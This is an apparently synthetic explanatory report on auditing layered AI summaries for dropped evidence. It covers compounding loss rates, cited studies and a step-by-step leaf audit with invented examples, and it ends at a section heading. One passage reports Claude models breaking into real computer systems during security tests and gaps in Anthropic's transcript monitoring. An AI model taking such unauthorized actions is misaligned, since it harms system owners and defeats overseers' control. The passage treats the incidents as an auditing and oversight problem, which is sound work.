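# Auditing Layered AI Summaries for Omitted Evidence

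## Summarization hierarchies and why a dropped finding cannot be traced

A summarization hierarchy condenses a body of documents too large for anyone to read. People or language models summarize each document, then summarize batches of those summaries, and repeat until a single report remains. Anyone relying on that report needs to know whether its statements are true and whether it omits something that would have changed their mind. Checking a statement against its source is routine, but a missing finding leaves no statement to check, so an audit for missing findings has to start from the raw documents.

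In *AI-Enabled Human Memory Manipulation*, a small study from September 2026, Sim, Eiger and Kohno asked chatbots to summarize a video of a car hitting a pedestrian. They used two 25-second animated clips, nearly identical except for a road sign, and ran each clip five times through ChatGPT-5.5 and five times through Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. The prompt asked for a factual, neutral summary of at least 300 words, which left plenty of room to mention the collision. According to the abstract, most of the summaries omitted the video's most central event. SmarterArticles' *AI Summaries Rewrite Memory* (2026) and Techno-Science's *ChatGPT can alter your memories* both report that 19 of the 20 summaries did not mention the collision. The researchers had also listed 19 key details, according to TecnoAndroid's *Riassunti IA, ChatGPT e Gemini riscrivono i ricordi di chi legge*, and the average summary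 omitted 51.6% of them, or about ten.

Twenty outputs from one prompt and two cartoonish clips cannot establish an error rate for summaries of text. All 20 summaries also contained mistakes, and 60% contained invented material such as extra vehicles, which an ordinary fact-check would catch, so these were not cases of pure omission. Some described a scene with no pedestrian, which suggests that the models misread the footage rather than judging the collision unimportant. The cause makes little difference to the reader. Removing every false sentence from one of those 19 summaries would leave an accurate description of a red car at a junction, with no indication that the car had run someone over.

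Readers who knew the source may not be able to repair such gaps from memory. In the same study, the researchers showed people one of the clips and, a day or two later, had them read a summary of it. Of those who read an accurate summary, 83.6% correctly remembered which road sign they had seen, compared with 44.8% of those who read a misleading one. The researchers had put the wrong sign into the misleading summaries themselves, so the experiment tested a swapped detail and is only loosely relevant to missing ones. In a hierarchy built over thousands of documents, the person reading the final report usually hasn't seen the sources.

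### How a hierarchy works

Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021), in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, worked out an early and influential version of the method at OpenAI. They wanted a model to summarize entire novels. The model, a fine-tuned GPT-3, could take in only 2,048 tokens (word fragments) at a time, and a novel runs to well over 100,000 words. Their solution was a tree:

1. A fixed algorithm cuts the book into chunks.
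2. The model summarizes each chunk. Where there is room, it also receives the summaries of earlier chunks, so that it knows the story so far.
3. The program joins neighboring summaries, typically 10 to 13 of them, and the same model summarizes the joined text.
4. Step 3 repeats until one summary of the whole book is left.

Each summary is five to ten times shorter than its input. Four layers of summaries were enough for books of several hundred thousand words.

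Wu and colleagues trained the model on human judgments of its summaries, and the tree also made those judgments practical to collect. Nobody can judge a summary of a book without reading the book, but the tree let a person judge one small step at a time. The researchers estimate that collecting the same kind of data without recursion would have cost over 50 times as much per data point. Later models accept far longer inputs than GPT-3 did, but people still read at the same speed. At ten minutes per document, one person would need about 1,670 hours, or most of a working year, to read 10,000 documents. An organization with that many documents can leave most of them unread or rely on some kind of condensed version.

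The people who graded a summary compared it only with its direct input, which above the bottom layer consisted of other summaries, so they could not tell what an earlier summary had left out. If the summary of a chapter omits a murder, the summary one layer up can omit it too and still earn full marks. Wu and colleagues also had the final summaries checked against the books themselves. For each of 40 popular books published in 2020, they paid two people to read the whole text and rate the final summaries. Those ratings were significantly lower than the ratings for any of the individual steps. The researchers attributed the difference to errors accumulating from layer to layer, and they noted that the finished summaries often left out important details. However, the ratings cover coherence and accuracy as well as coverage, so they do not show how much of the drop came from missing content.

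### Omission and ordinary compression

In this report, a *leaf* is one raw source document at the bottom of the hierarchy. Wu and colleagues use the word for the lowest summarization task, but an auditor needs a name for the document itself. A *node* is one summary, a *branch* is a node together with everything beneath it, and a *layer* is all the nodes at the same height.

A summarization hierarchy has to discard almost everything in its leaves. A final report of 5,000 words on 10,000 documents has room for an average of half a word per document, so missing content is a fault only when it is *decisive evidence*, meaning content in a leaf that would change the report's conclusion, or the action someone takes on it, if the reader knew it. An *omission* is decisive evidence that is in a leaf but not in the final report. Leaving out anything else is the ordinary compression people want from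 a summary.

The line between them depends on the question the report is meant to answer. One of the books in the OpenAI study was Barack Obama's memoir *A Promised Land*. The best human-written summary opens with his youth in Hawaii, his marriage and the strain politics put on it. The best-rated model summary opens with his election in 2008 and goes on to the economy, health care and the raid on Osama bin Laden's compound. A reader who wants to know how Obama governed loses little by reading the model's summary, but one who wants to know how his career strained his family would miss nearly everything of interest, even if every sentence in it is true.

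A second complication is that a summarizer often cannot tell which details will turn out to be decisive. Wu and colleagues mention mystery novels, where an early detail becomes important only in light of a later chapter. They also describe information spread thinly over a whole book, such as small signs of growing resentment between two characters, each too minor for a chapter summary. In that second case no single leaf is decisive, so the definition above fits awkwardly. It fits best where one document holds a finding that would change the outcome, such as a failed test, a retraction or a credible complaint. These are also the cases in which an auditor can say with some confidence that a summarizer made a mistake.

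### Backward and forward checks

An auditor can compare a summary with its sources in two directions. In a *backward check*, the auditor starts from a claim in the summary and looks for support in the sources, which reveals unsupported claims. In a *forward check*, the auditor starts from a source and looks for its content in the summary, which reveals omissions.

Hierarchies make the backward check easier. Wu and colleagues say one advantage of their design is that a person with access to the tree can trace an isolated fact in a summary back to the original text. Citations serve the same purpose in a report with sources. But a reader can only trace a fact that appears in the summary or report, and someone who has never heard of a finding has no reason to look for it.

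Financial auditors have long drawn this distinction. In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets the standards for auditors of listed companies. Its standard on audit evidence, *AS 1105*, separates several assertions that a company's management makes when it publishes accounts. One is existence or occurrence, which means that the assets exist and the recorded transactions took place. Another is completeness, which means that everything that belongs in the accounts is in them. An auditor tests existence by picking an entry in the ledger and asking for the document behind it, and tests completeness by picking a document and looking for its entry in the ledger.

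The two tests cannot stand in for each other. Under the PCAOB's *AS 2315*, which covers sampling, an auditor who suspects that items are missing from an account cannot find them by sampling the recorded items, and has to draw the sample from a source that includes the missing ones. To find sales that a company made but never booked, for instance, the auditor starts from shipping documents. To find purchases missing from the list of unpaid bills, the auditor starts from later cash payments. More effort in the wrong direction does not help either. An auditor could ask every customer on the books to confirm what they owe, and would still learn nothing about a customer whose debt the company never recorded. The PCAOB classes this as nonsampling risk, since it remains even when the auditor examines every item. (The paragraph with that example changes on December 15, 2026.)

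The ledger analogy is limited because a report is supposed to leave out most of what is in the leaves. A ledger should contain every sale, so a shipping document without an entry is clearly an error. Someone running a forward check on a summary must judge whether the leaf's content is decisive, and then whether the report conveys it in some form, perhaps in other words or merged into a broader statement. People and language models both find it hard to notice that something is absent.

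### Three documents

The following invented case is small enough to check by hand. A water utility has closed a well because of arsenic and wants to know whether it can reopen it. The legal limit is 10 micrograms per liter. The file holds three documents:

- a laboratory report from March, with 40 samples between 4 and 7 micrograms per liter;
- an engineer's note that the new filter runs as specified;
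- a letter from the laboratory in April, with a warning that its instrument had been showing half the true concentration.

The summary reads: "In March the laboratory reported 40 samples, all below the limit. The new filter runs as specified. The well can reopen."

Every sentence passes the backward check. The March report does contain 40 values below 10, the engineer did confirm in the note that the filter works, and the recommendation follows from those two facts. The recommendation is still wrong, because the true concentrations lay between 8 and 14 micrograms and part of the water was over the limit. Someone with all three documents would keep the well closed and order new tests.

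The summary's last sentence, "The well can reopen," depends on the two cited documents and on an unstated condition that nothing else in the file counts against it. No citation can support that condition. Someone has to read the rest of the file, which the backward check never requires. If a forward check happens to start from the April letter, the checker finds the problem immediately, because they learn that the March readings were half the true values, look for this in the summary, and don't find it.

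A careful backward checker would sometimes come across the letter anyway. If the summary also contained the sentence "The laboratory has since recalibrated its instrument", with a reference to the letter, a curious checker might read the whole letter and see what was wrong. But the checker's task is to establish whether the letter supports that one sentence, and it does. A checking program that receives only the cited passage cannot detect anything outside it. Backward checks therefore find omissions occasionally, by luck, and mostly in documents that the summary cites.

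The letter becomes harder to recover when the well is part of a larger hierarchy. Another summarizer merges this summary with 19 others, for other wells, and writes that all the wells under review can reopen. The merged summary is faithful to its input, as is the one above it, so comparing each with its input reveals no error. The error happened at one node, and only comparing that node with the original documents can reveal it. Someone who traces claims down from the top will reach the March report and the engineer's note, find nothing wrong with either, and stop.

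### The running example

An invented hierarchy of realistic size makes it possible to put numbers on all this. It has 10,000 leaves and four summarization steps.

| Step | Summaries produced | Input to each summary | Leaves beneath each summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 1 document | 1 |
| 2 | 500 | 20 summaries | 20 |
| 3 | 20 | 25 summaries | 500 |
| 4 | 1 (the final report) | 20 summaries | 10,000 |

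The hierarchy contains 10,521 summaries. If summaries are about the same length in every layer, each merging step shortens its input by a factor of 20 to 25, well above the factor of 5 to 10 that Wu and colleagues aimed for.

Of the 10,000 leaves, 20 are decisive. If these are scattered at random, about 480 of the 500 summaries produced in step 2 cover no decisive leaf. Most of the others cover exactly one, alongside 19 documents of no special importance. A summarizer at that layer therefore rarely receives decisive evidence, and when it does, the evidence looks like an exception to what the other documents have in common.

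Suppose a decisive finding has a 93% chance of surviving each of the four steps. Its chance of surviving all of them is 0.93⁴, or about 75%, so about 15 of the 20 decisive findings reach the final report and about 5 are lost. If the report cites 300 of the 10,000 documents, an auditor can check every citation and still leave 9,700 documents unopened, and the lost findings are most likely among those. The 93% figure is an assumption meant to represent a summarizer that does well at each step. Measured omission rates vary considerably with the model and the material.

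## How evidence is lost, and how losses add up across layers

A finding can drop out of a hierarchy of summaries for several unrelated reasons. Some remove findings roughly at random, while others remove the same kind of finding at every layer, which makes it harder to calculate how losses add up.

### How a finding drops out

Length is the most obvious cause of lost evidence. In the running example, a step-2 summarizer reads 20 summaries and writes one of about the same length. If each has 400 words, every document gets 20 words on average. The instructions don't always account for this loss. *Don't Scroll Back* (2026), a paper on memory for dialogue systems, prints the prompts for one hierarchical summarizer. Each merge prompt includes an instruction to preserve all proper nouns, technical terms and factual details, and the final one adds a strict token limit. If the input has more details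 than fit within that limit, the model cannot follow both instructions, and the prompt doesn't specify which details to drop.

In *MaxIM*, Jeong, Tennenholtz and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of such a limit. They had Gemini 2.5 Flash read scientific papers in chunks of about 500 tokens and rewrite one running summary after each chunk. A model that saw only the final summary then answered multiple-choice questions, losing points for wrong guesses. It scored 31.3% with summaries of up to 500 tokens and 64.3% with summaries of up to 2,000. Training the summarizer on questions of the same kind raised the 500-token score to 66.4%. So although the limit forces the summarizer to leave things out, a good part of the loss comes from poor choices about what to keep.

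Without other instructions, a summarizer tends to keep what its inputs have in common. That is right for most purposes, since a digest of 20 inspection reports should describe a typical inspection. But if only one report mentions a cracked valve, that report is a twentieth of the material and can easily be left out. Short passages within a document can be lost in the same way, even when they are important. *Spot the BlindSpots* (Mayilvaghanan, Gupta and Kumar, 2025), a study of call-center summaries, points out that a turn as short as "I don't consent" can carry legally binding intent. The study also found biases that have little to do with frequency. All 20 models it tested gave too much weight to the early part of a call and to negative sentiment, and too little to directives and rapport-building.

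When inputs conflict, a summarizer may side with the majority, even though the majority can be wrong. In the water utility's file, one letter contradicted 40 readings and explained why all 40 were wrong together. *RGMem* (2025), which describes a layered memory for language agents, gives some support for siding with the majority. It proves that a majority verdict over equally noisy observations carries more information about a hidden trait than any single observation. For example, if three independent observations are each wrong 20% of the time, the majority is wrong only 10.4% of the time. But the theorem assumes that all the observations are equally reliable, and it compares the majority with one observation, not with the full set.

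Zhu, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus*, studied systems in which several language models play medical specialists, discuss a case and merge their views. They used an automated auditor to follow 14,400 cases across six system designs. In 5.11% of the cases, an incorrect consensus suppressed a correct minority view. The rate among cases with a correct minority view must be higher, because the 14,400 include cases without one. The 5.11% figure is also approximate, because medical experts rejected 48 of the 200 positive verdicts they reviewed from the auditor, which covered ten kinds of failure. Deference to an authoritative role grew with repeated merging, from 35.30% at the first synthesis step to 68.75% by the third, though this may be because the cases that need a third round are the hardest ones.

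Rewriting can also remove a qualification while keeping the rest of the sentence. *EAIR* (Ma, Shukla and colleagues, 2026), a study of language-model agents in simulated companies, traces one such case. In a meeting, a finance manager says they are personally inclined to support an 18% discount, which the pricing committee has not approved. A later summary omits that qualification, the customer database lists the request as reviewed, and the final email presents the discount to the customer as approved. Across 150 runs, 38 final emails (25.3%) misstated whether the discount had been approved or had even gone to the committee. The error mostly entered after the first summary, with 3 of 146 deal summaries misstating the decision, compared with 43 of 150 database entries.

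Ma and colleagues call this information-state drift. Their list of 13 risks separately includes incomplete evidence transfer, in which handoffs and summaries fail to keep the evidence complete. This second risk is the closest match to omission as defined here, but it is not among the five they tested, so they give no rate for it.

A milder version of the same problem makes details vaguer without making them false. *From Lossy to Verified* (2026), a paper on memory for AI agents, describes a summary that replaces "Sweden" with "her home country." *KV-LTM* (2026), another paper on memory, gives the example of an instruction to use type hints everywhere in a program, which is much weaker without the word "everywhere." It cites a test with 200 planted facts, in which summarization kept 14.0% exactly and retrieval from the stored text kept 89.5%. The test's author was comparing these methods with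 their own system.

Finally, some systems exclude rare items on purpose. Anthropic's Clio, which groups conversations with its Claude models by topic and summarizes the groups, withholds groups below a minimum size so that no summary exposes an individual user. *RGMem* holds back uncorroborated content to keep stray errors out of higher layers. Both rules suit their purpose, but neither distinguishes errors from important findings that appear only once. If the running example required at least five documents per topic, a decisive finding that appears in only one document would be excluded at that step, however good the summarizer was.

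### The compounding rule

Whatever the cause, losses multiply. At the running example's 93% per step, the 20 decisive findings shrink to 18.6 on average after step 1, then to 17.3, 16.1 and 15.0. In general, if the steps keep shares r₁, r₂, … rₖ of what reaches them, the share that reaches the final report is

r₁ × r₂ × … × rₖ,

or rᵏ if all the rates are equal.

| Survival rate per step | Lost out of 20 after two steps | Lost out of 20 after four steps | Share surviving four steps |
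|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.4 | 0.8 | 96% |
| 97% | 1.2 | 2.3 | 89% |
| 93% | 2.7 | 5.0 | 75% |
| 90% | 3.8 | 6.9 | 66% |
| 80% | 7.2 | 11.8 | 41% |

For a four-step process to lose only one finding in 20, each step would have to keep 98.7% of the findings it receives. Using fewer steps would reduce the loss if each step still kept the same share, but that share would probably fall because each step would have to compress more.

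The product also doesn't show where the losses happen. Three steps that each keep 99% of findings and one that keeps 77% lose five findings in total, the same number as four steps that each keep 93%. In the first case, repairing the 77% step would solve most of the problem.

### Where independence fails

Multiplying the survival rates for each step gives the exact overall rate if each one is measured on the findings that reach that step. Testing each step separately on fresh material is easier, but multiplying those rates assumes that surviving one step does not change a finding's chance of surviving the next.

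If that assumption is wrong, the formula's estimate can be too low or too high. Suppose the summarizer always drops one kind of finding, which makes up 7% of the total, and keeps the rest. Every test on fresh material will show 93% of findings kept, and the formula will predict 75% overall. The true figure is 93%, because all the losses happen at step 1. But a finding that step 1 has shortened to half a sentence is probably easier to drop at step 2 than the well-described one in the test, and then the estimate is too high.

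Losses can also be correlated, which leaves the average loss at five but changes the spread around it. If each of the 20 findings is kept or lost independently, the hierarchy loses between two and nine of them about 96% of the time, and the chance that all 20 get through is 0.3%. If all 20 concern the same factory and pass through the same branch, one bad merge can remove them all. In the extreme case, where they are either all kept or all lost, the final report contains all 20 three times out of four and none otherwise. At the last merge, a summarizer that ignores one of its 20 inputs discards everything that 500 documents contributed.

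A finding is less likely to be lost if it appears in two documents, especially if they are summarized in different branches. It then disappears only if both copies do, which happens about 6% of the time, compared with 25% for a single copy. If both documents fall into the same step-2 batch, the copies merge early and share the remaining three steps, so the chance of loss is about 20%. These figures assume that the copies are lost independently until they merge, which is doubtful when the same model processes both with the same prompt. A decisive finding, such as the one in the laboratory's letter, may also appear in only one document.

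### Why no later layer can restore a lost finding

If a second water-utility file were identical to the first except that it had no letter from the laboratory, the summary from the earlier example would fit both files word for word. Someone who had only the summary could not tell which file it came from, and neither could a summarizer one layer up. The summarizer might add from general knowledge that the utility should check its instruments, but it would have the same reason to add that for the file without the letter.

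Information theory has a name for this, the data processing inequality. *From Unstructured Recall to Schema-Grounded Memory* (2026) states it in a simple form. Let X be the original text, Z a compressed version of it, and A the answer to some later question. Then

I(A; Z) ≤ I(A; X),

where I is mutual information, a measure of how much one thing reveals about another. Yan, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *ConCise*, apply the inequality to a summary that a system rewrites again and again. With each rewrite, the summary's information about facts from an early round can shrink or stay the same, but it cannot grow. They assume that later rounds do not retrieve the same facts again. Their assumption also points to the only way out, which is to get the finding from somewhere else, such as another leaf or the original document.

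Better reasoning at the top layer can't make up for evidence lost below it. *Reclaim Evaluation* (2026) tested three off-the-shelf memory tools, with a small model writing the notes, and found that their default compression tended to keep the conclusion and drop its source. It attributes the resulting errors to missing information rather than bad reasoning. Even recognizing that a summary lacks information may not prevent an error. In *From Lossy to Verified*, missing information accounted for 41.3% of the errors a system made when it answered from summaries alone. The system's router, which decides whether a summary is enough, had already classed the summary as insufficient in 72.0% of the failures.

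Even if losses cannot be undone, their total can be limited. Jeong and colleagues prove such a limit for a running summary. The loss at each step is the information about the target, meaning whatever the reader will eventually need to know, that was in the summarizer's input but is missing from the new summary. If no step loses more than ε, the total loss after t steps is at most t × ε. The same logic applies to counts of findings. If each of four steps loses at most 7% of the findings that reach it, the total loss is at most 28%, and in the running example it is 25%.

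The proof rests on three assumptions:

- The summarizer works only from what it has observed and has no access to the target.
- The agent that uses the summary acts on the summary and the latest observation alone.
- Rewards and new observations depend on the past only through the target and the current action.

The third condition is demanding because it requires that, once the target is fixed, earlier chunks of a document give no further information about the next one. Real documents satisfy this only roughly. The proof is also limited to a single summary that grows over time, whereas a hierarchy merges many. One can treat a whole layer as a single step and add up the losses across layers, but a small loss per node can still add up to a large loss per layer, because step 1 alone has 10,000 nodes.

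For an auditor, the more serious weakness is that mutual information is an average. Suppose one file in 10,000 contains a decisive warning. Learning whether a given file has one provides only about 0.0015 bits of information on average, so a summarizer could drop every such warning and stay well within a limit of 0.01 bits per step.

### What a single step loses

Some of the most detailed measurements come from studies of AI scribes, which draft a clinical note from the conversation between clinician and patient. *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) ran 142 consultations through three commercial products and collected 565 notes. A language model checked each note for errors in twelve passes. Two models then tried to refute each candidate error that had passed a filter for importance, and a third decided when they disagreed. Of 5,898 candidates, 618 survived, and 177 notes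 (31.3%) contained at least one of these. Two clinicians each checked a separate sample of the surviving errors, and one upheld 20 of 21 while the other upheld 12 of 12.

Omissions made up 143 of the 618 findings, or 23.1%, and appeared in 15.4% of the notes. In one case the clinician asked about allergies and the patient answered, but the note recorded no allergy status next to a new prescription. One product repeatedly left out the diagnosis the clinician had stated aloud, accounting for 53 findings over 22 consultations. Neither of the other products had any findings of this kind, and Fox and colleagues attributed the pattern to the product's note format. A loss caused by a note format isn't random, since the same format will omit the same item every time.

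Earlier audits of AI-written notes look much worse, with omissions making up 54% to 86.3% of all errors. Most of that difference may not come from the scribes, because the share also depends on how many other errors reviewers count and how strict they are. Fox and colleagues tested the effect of strictness by giving the same model the same candidate errors under two instructions. The model confirmed 9.3% of them under the strict instruction and 79.0% under the lenient one. The one earlier study that also counted affected notes found omissions in 18% of them, close to the 15.4% that Fox and colleagues found. Both stages of their census can miss real errors, so its rates are probably too low.

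None of these figures is a survival rate, meaning the share of important facts that a summary keeps. The census counts notes with a failure, and each consultation contains many important facts. The call-center study comes somewhat closer to measuring survival. Mayilvaghanan and colleagues had 20 models summarize 2,500 real calls, used GPT-4o to label the content of each call and summary by category, and calculated coverage, the share of a call's categories that reappear in its summary.

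Average coverage was 80.7%. The best model reached 82.2% and the worst 78.0%, so the choice of model made little difference. The kind of content made a large one:

| Content | Average coverage |
|---|---|
| Speakers | 98.1% |
| Urgency | 92.5% |
| Proposed solutions | 84.7% |
| Topics | 77.5% |
| Agent's actions | 67.5% |
| Types of names, numbers and other entities | 53.7% |

An auditor can use differences like these to decide which sources to sample more heavily. The differences also suggest that 93% is a generous assumption for findings that depend on a name or a number. The summaries were on average 23.8 times shorter than the calls, about the same compression as each merging step in the running example. Models that compressed more tended to cover less (correlation −0.62).

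Coverage is still only a rough measure of how much evidence survives. It can overstate survival because a category counts as covered even if the summary includes only one of the three reference numbers a caller gave. It can also understate how much of the important evidence survives, because many of the missing categories would not have changed anyone's decision.

Instructions can reduce these losses slightly. A prompt that named the known gaps raised coverage by an average of 3.6 points across nine models, though the summaries usually got longer. OpenAI's o4-mini was an exception, as its coverage rose by 2.1 points while its summaries got shorter.

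### What several layers lose

Few measurements cover more than one layer of summarization, and most of those are of conversations or running notes. The whole-book ratings from Wu and colleagues come from a real tree of summaries, but they do not measure missing content separately.

The most direct figure comes second-hand from *KV-LTM*, which cites a preprint in which one pass of 36.7-fold compression made 60% of 2,000 stored facts irrecoverable, and three successive rounds of compression lost 54% of a project's constraints. If the three rounds were equally lossy, each kept about 77%. At that rate, four steps would leave about 7 of the 20 decisive findings in the running example instead of 15. However, project constraints are not findings in documents, and the rounds may not have been equally lossy.

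*KV-LTM* also reports a benchmark on which GPT-4 Turbo scored 35.3% with recursive summarization and 94.4% with the full conversation. Different teams ran the two tests with different versions of the model, so the gap can't be attributed to summarizing alone.

Jeong and colleagues tested whether details from early in a paper survive repeated rewriting of its summary. They asked questions about chunks 3 to 7 of a paper after the summarizer had updated its summary another 13 to 22 times. The summarizer without special training scored 17.4%, compared with 31.3% on questions about papers as a whole. The trained one scored 48.6%, compared with 66.4%. The two tests used different questions and papers, so the lower scores suggest that early details are lost but don't cleanly measure how much.

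Errors do not always reach the top layer. In *EAIR*, the workflow caught 60 of 96 cases of incorrect information before it reached the customer. By the argument above, catching an error takes more than the faulty handoff itself, so the correct status had presumably survived in another document.

Even systems built to merge in several layers may be tested with only one. *SPD-RAG* (Akay, Kartal and colleagues, 2026) assigns one agent to each document and merges the agents' findings, recursively if there are too many for one pass. In a test on 102 questions from a benchmark with about 11 documents per question, the findings for each question fit into a single merge, so the recursive part never ran. The system scored 58.1 out of 100, while a model given all the documents at once scored 68.0. Part of that gap may come from the agents, which ran on a cheaper model and saw only retrieved passages.

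None of these studies tracks individual findings from raw documents up through a tree of summaries. Anyone who wants to know what share of findings survives in a particular hierarchy has to measure it in that hierarchy, starting from the raw documents.

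## The leaf audit, step by step

A leaf audit measures a hierarchy's losses by following a random sample of leaves up through every layer. It has seven steps:

1. List every leaf, including files that failed to load.
2. Freeze all the layers by saving every summary as it stands.
3. Draw leaves from the list at random.
4. Read each drawn leaf and write down its decisive content before opening any summary.
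5. Look for that content in each summary above the leaf, and record where it disappears.
6. Put a missing item back into the final report and ask whether the conclusion changes.
7. Repair the branch, inspect its siblings (the other inputs of the node that failed), and decide whether to draw more leaves.

Suppose the 10,000 leaves of the running example are test reports on one model of backup generator, each from a different site. A hospital network wants to know whether it can rely on this model in all its hospitals, some of which are in places with very cold winters. Report 6,214 comes from a data center in the mountains, where three of eight generators failed to start at −15 °C. Nearly all the other reports describe tests in mild weather. The final report says that the generators start reliably and suit every hospital.

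### Listing, freezing and drawing

The list of leaves should come from wherever the organization keeps its documents, because the summarizer's log covers only the files it could read. If the archive holds 10,150 files and the log lists 10,000, the other 150 might be scans without readable text, password-protected files or unopened attachments. Any decisive finding in them was lost before the first summary, and an auditor who works from the log will never count it.

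Anthropic ran into this problem in 2026, while looking for cases in which its Claude models had broken into real computer systems during security tests. It first scanned the roughly 141,000 transcripts in which it believed Claude could have had internet access, and reported three incidents in July. In August, while assembling transcripts for METR, an outside organization that evaluates AI models, staff found a set that the first search had missed. That set contained a fourth incident, which no sample of the original 141,000 could have included. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that a first pass flagged, and found no other case as severe.

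Anthropic's routine monitoring had a similar gap. Anthropic concedes in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that its earlier work on monitoring internal use had left out evaluations, for which staff generally ran automated reviews afterwards on only a sample of transcripts.

The auditor freezes the running example by saving all 10,521 summaries, the prompts, the model version and a record of which summary went into which. The intermediate summaries are the easiest to lose, since people often keep only the final report. If a language model has to write them again, the text may differ, and the auditor would then trace findings through summaries that played no part in the report. The auditor freezes everything before drawing the sample, so that nobody can improve only the branches about to be inspected.

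A random number generator then picks the leaves, which gives every leaf on the list a known chance of selection. The auditor has to read every selected leaf and can't replace an illegible scan with the next document, because that would remove the kind of leaf a summarizer is likely to have mishandled. Only one leaf in 500 is decisive in this example, so most draws turn up nothing and the auditor needs a lot of them. One of the draws is report 6,214.

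### Writing down what matters

The auditor reads report 6,214 before any of the summaries above it, because someone who has already read that results were mostly positive may take three failed starts for a minor exception.

The auditor also has to know who will use the final report and for what. *Information Satisfaction* (2026) describes one way to make this explicit, as part of a method for scoring summaries from the reader's side. A model receives a description of a reader and their query, then lists the specific information a good summary should contain for that person. For the hospital network, the list would probably include starting reliability and fuel consumption. It might not include cold-weather problems, because a reader who has never heard of them has no reason to ask. The auditor should therefore also note anything in the leaf that would surprise the reader.

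For report 6,214, the auditor writes down one item, that three of eight generators failed to start at −15 °C, and turns it into three questions: whether any generators failed to start, how many failed, and at what temperature. If a leaf contains nothing decisive, the auditor records that too, so that nobody later assumes the leaf went unread.

At this step, a model with the same instructions as the summarizer will probably overlook the same things. But an auditor who treats every oddity as decisive will report many "losses" that are mostly ordinary compression.

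### What counts as survival

Summaries rarely repeat the leaf's wording, so the auditor needs a definition of survival that doesn't depend on exact wording. One option is to count an item as surviving if questions answerable from the leaf get the same answers from the summary.

Gong, Sur and colleagues (2026), in *Rate-distortion Assessment for Hierarchical Content Summarization*, give this idea a mathematical form. They treat two documents as equivalent if both lead to consistent answers to the same set of questions. If a source yields N questions and a summary helps answer k of them, the summary's distortion is

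D = N − k.

Plotting distortion against length then shows how well a summarizer uses the space it has.

The hierarchy in their summarization test is in the questions, which run from general to detailed. The test did not involve stacked summaries, despite the title, so it doesn't measure what happens between one layer and the next. The researchers used passages from QuALITY, a reading-comprehension dataset whose passages average about 5,000 tokens. GPT-5.2 generated the questions, each model under test wrote single summaries of increasing length, and GPT-4.1-mini answered the questions from those summaries. Small models did about as well as larger ones below 300 words but made little use of extra length above 500 words. Some longer summaries led to more wrong answers, possibly because contradictions or invented content confused the model answering the questions.

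Before using the method, an auditor would have to change how it weights questions and where it gets them. Within each level of detail, Gong and colleagues give all questions equal weight, so a summary that answers 19 of 20 has the same distortion whether the missing answer is a technician's name or the reason to keep a well closed. GPT-5.2 derived the questions from one-sentence summaries of parts of the passage, following a prompt to prefer fewer, more general points when in doubt. If those sentences leave out a finding, no question covers it and the test cannot detect its loss, so the auditor's questions should come from the raw leaf.

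The auditor must also decide how generous to be. *Preserving What Matters* (2026) counts a question as answered if the summary gives a reader enough information to answer it, and requires the model to list the sentences it relied on. The paper calls this a softer criterion and notes that it tends to produce higher scores than a companion measure with a similar structure. *LongSumEval* (2026) is stricter. Its prompt tells the model to use only what the summary explicitly states and to answer "UNANSWERABLE" when that isn't enough. (It also includes a backward check, in which questions about the summary's claims have to get matching answers from the document.)

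The judge prompt in *From Lossy to Verified* is stricter still, at least about detail. A summary must contain the exact dates, numbers and names, related but vague statements don't count, and the judge must answer "no" if there is any doubt. The paper's reason is that a summary wrongly marked as sufficient teaches the system not to go back to the source. The same reasoning applies to an audit. Checkers make both kinds of mistake, but wrongly marking an item as present is worse because it ends the search, while wrongly marking it as absent only requires another reading.

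Forward checks of this kind can be small. In *RECON* (2025), which describes a system that condenses search results before a model answers a question, researchers checked 100 cases and found 14 in which the summary had lost relevant information from the retrieved document. If the cases were a random sample, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 8% to 22%. The summarizer was also given the user's question. A summarizer that condenses 20 generator reports works from only a general idea of what the hospital network will want to know, which should make its task harder.

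### Finding the layer of loss

Report 6,214 has only one summary above it in each layer, so the auditor has to read just four of the 10,521.

| Text | Relevant wording | Did any fail? | How many? | Temperature? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaf | Three of eight generators failed to start at −15 °C | Yes | 3 of 8 | −15 °C |
| Step 1 summary | Three of eight generators did not start in a test at −15 °C | Yes | 3 of 8 | −15 °C |
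| Step 2 summary | One site reported failures | Yes | No answer | No answer |
| Step 3 summary | Results were mostly positive | Unclear | No answer | No answer |
| Final report | The generators start reliably | No | No answer | No answer |

An auditor who looked only at the final report would know that the finding was missing, but not which summarizer to fix. The middle rows are harder to judge. A generous rule would count "mostly positive" as an answer to the first question, because "mostly" implies exceptions, but a strict rule would not. Few readers would take those words as a warning that generators fail in the cold.

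The auditor should check the final report even after finding a gap lower down. If a similar failure at another site had reached the final report through a different branch, the hospital network would know about the problem even though this branch had lost its copy. An auditor who stopped at the first gap would then wrongly count the problem as omitted.

With enough decisive items, the auditor can also use the records to calculate a survival rate for each step, counting only the items that reached it, as the compounding rule requires. If 40 items reach step 3 and 30 come out, the rate there is 75%, and step 3 is probably a good place to start repairs.

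### Putting the finding back

To find out whether the missing item is decisive, the auditor adds a sentence to the final report saying that three of eight generators at one site failed to start at −15 °C, then asks the people responsible whether they would still install the generators everywhere. The item is decisive because the hospital network would presumably want a cold-weather test first, or heated generator rooms in its mountain hospitals.

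The test is worth repeating with the weaker wording from step 2. "One site reported failures," next to thousands of good results, would probably not change anyone's mind. So the summarizer had already dropped the decisive details, the number and the temperature, at step 2, even though a mention of failures survived until step 3. An auditor who searched only for the word "failures" would repair the wrong node.

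The test can exaggerate an item's importance, because a single sentence that an auditor has obviously just added looks important whatever it says. To measure this effect, the auditor can give some reviewers a version with an unimportant sentence added instead, without telling reviewers which version they have. Reviewers may still disagree about how serious the item is. If a language model draws the conclusion, the auditor should run it several times with and without the item, because its answers may vary even on the same input.

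Other leaves can change the result too. If the manufacturer has since replaced a faulty heater in every unit, report 6,214 may no longer matter, so the auditor should add both facts back at the same time. Failures at five sites might each seem too minor to change the decision but be decisive as a group, and an auditor who tested them one at a time would wrongly dismiss all five.

### Repairing the branch

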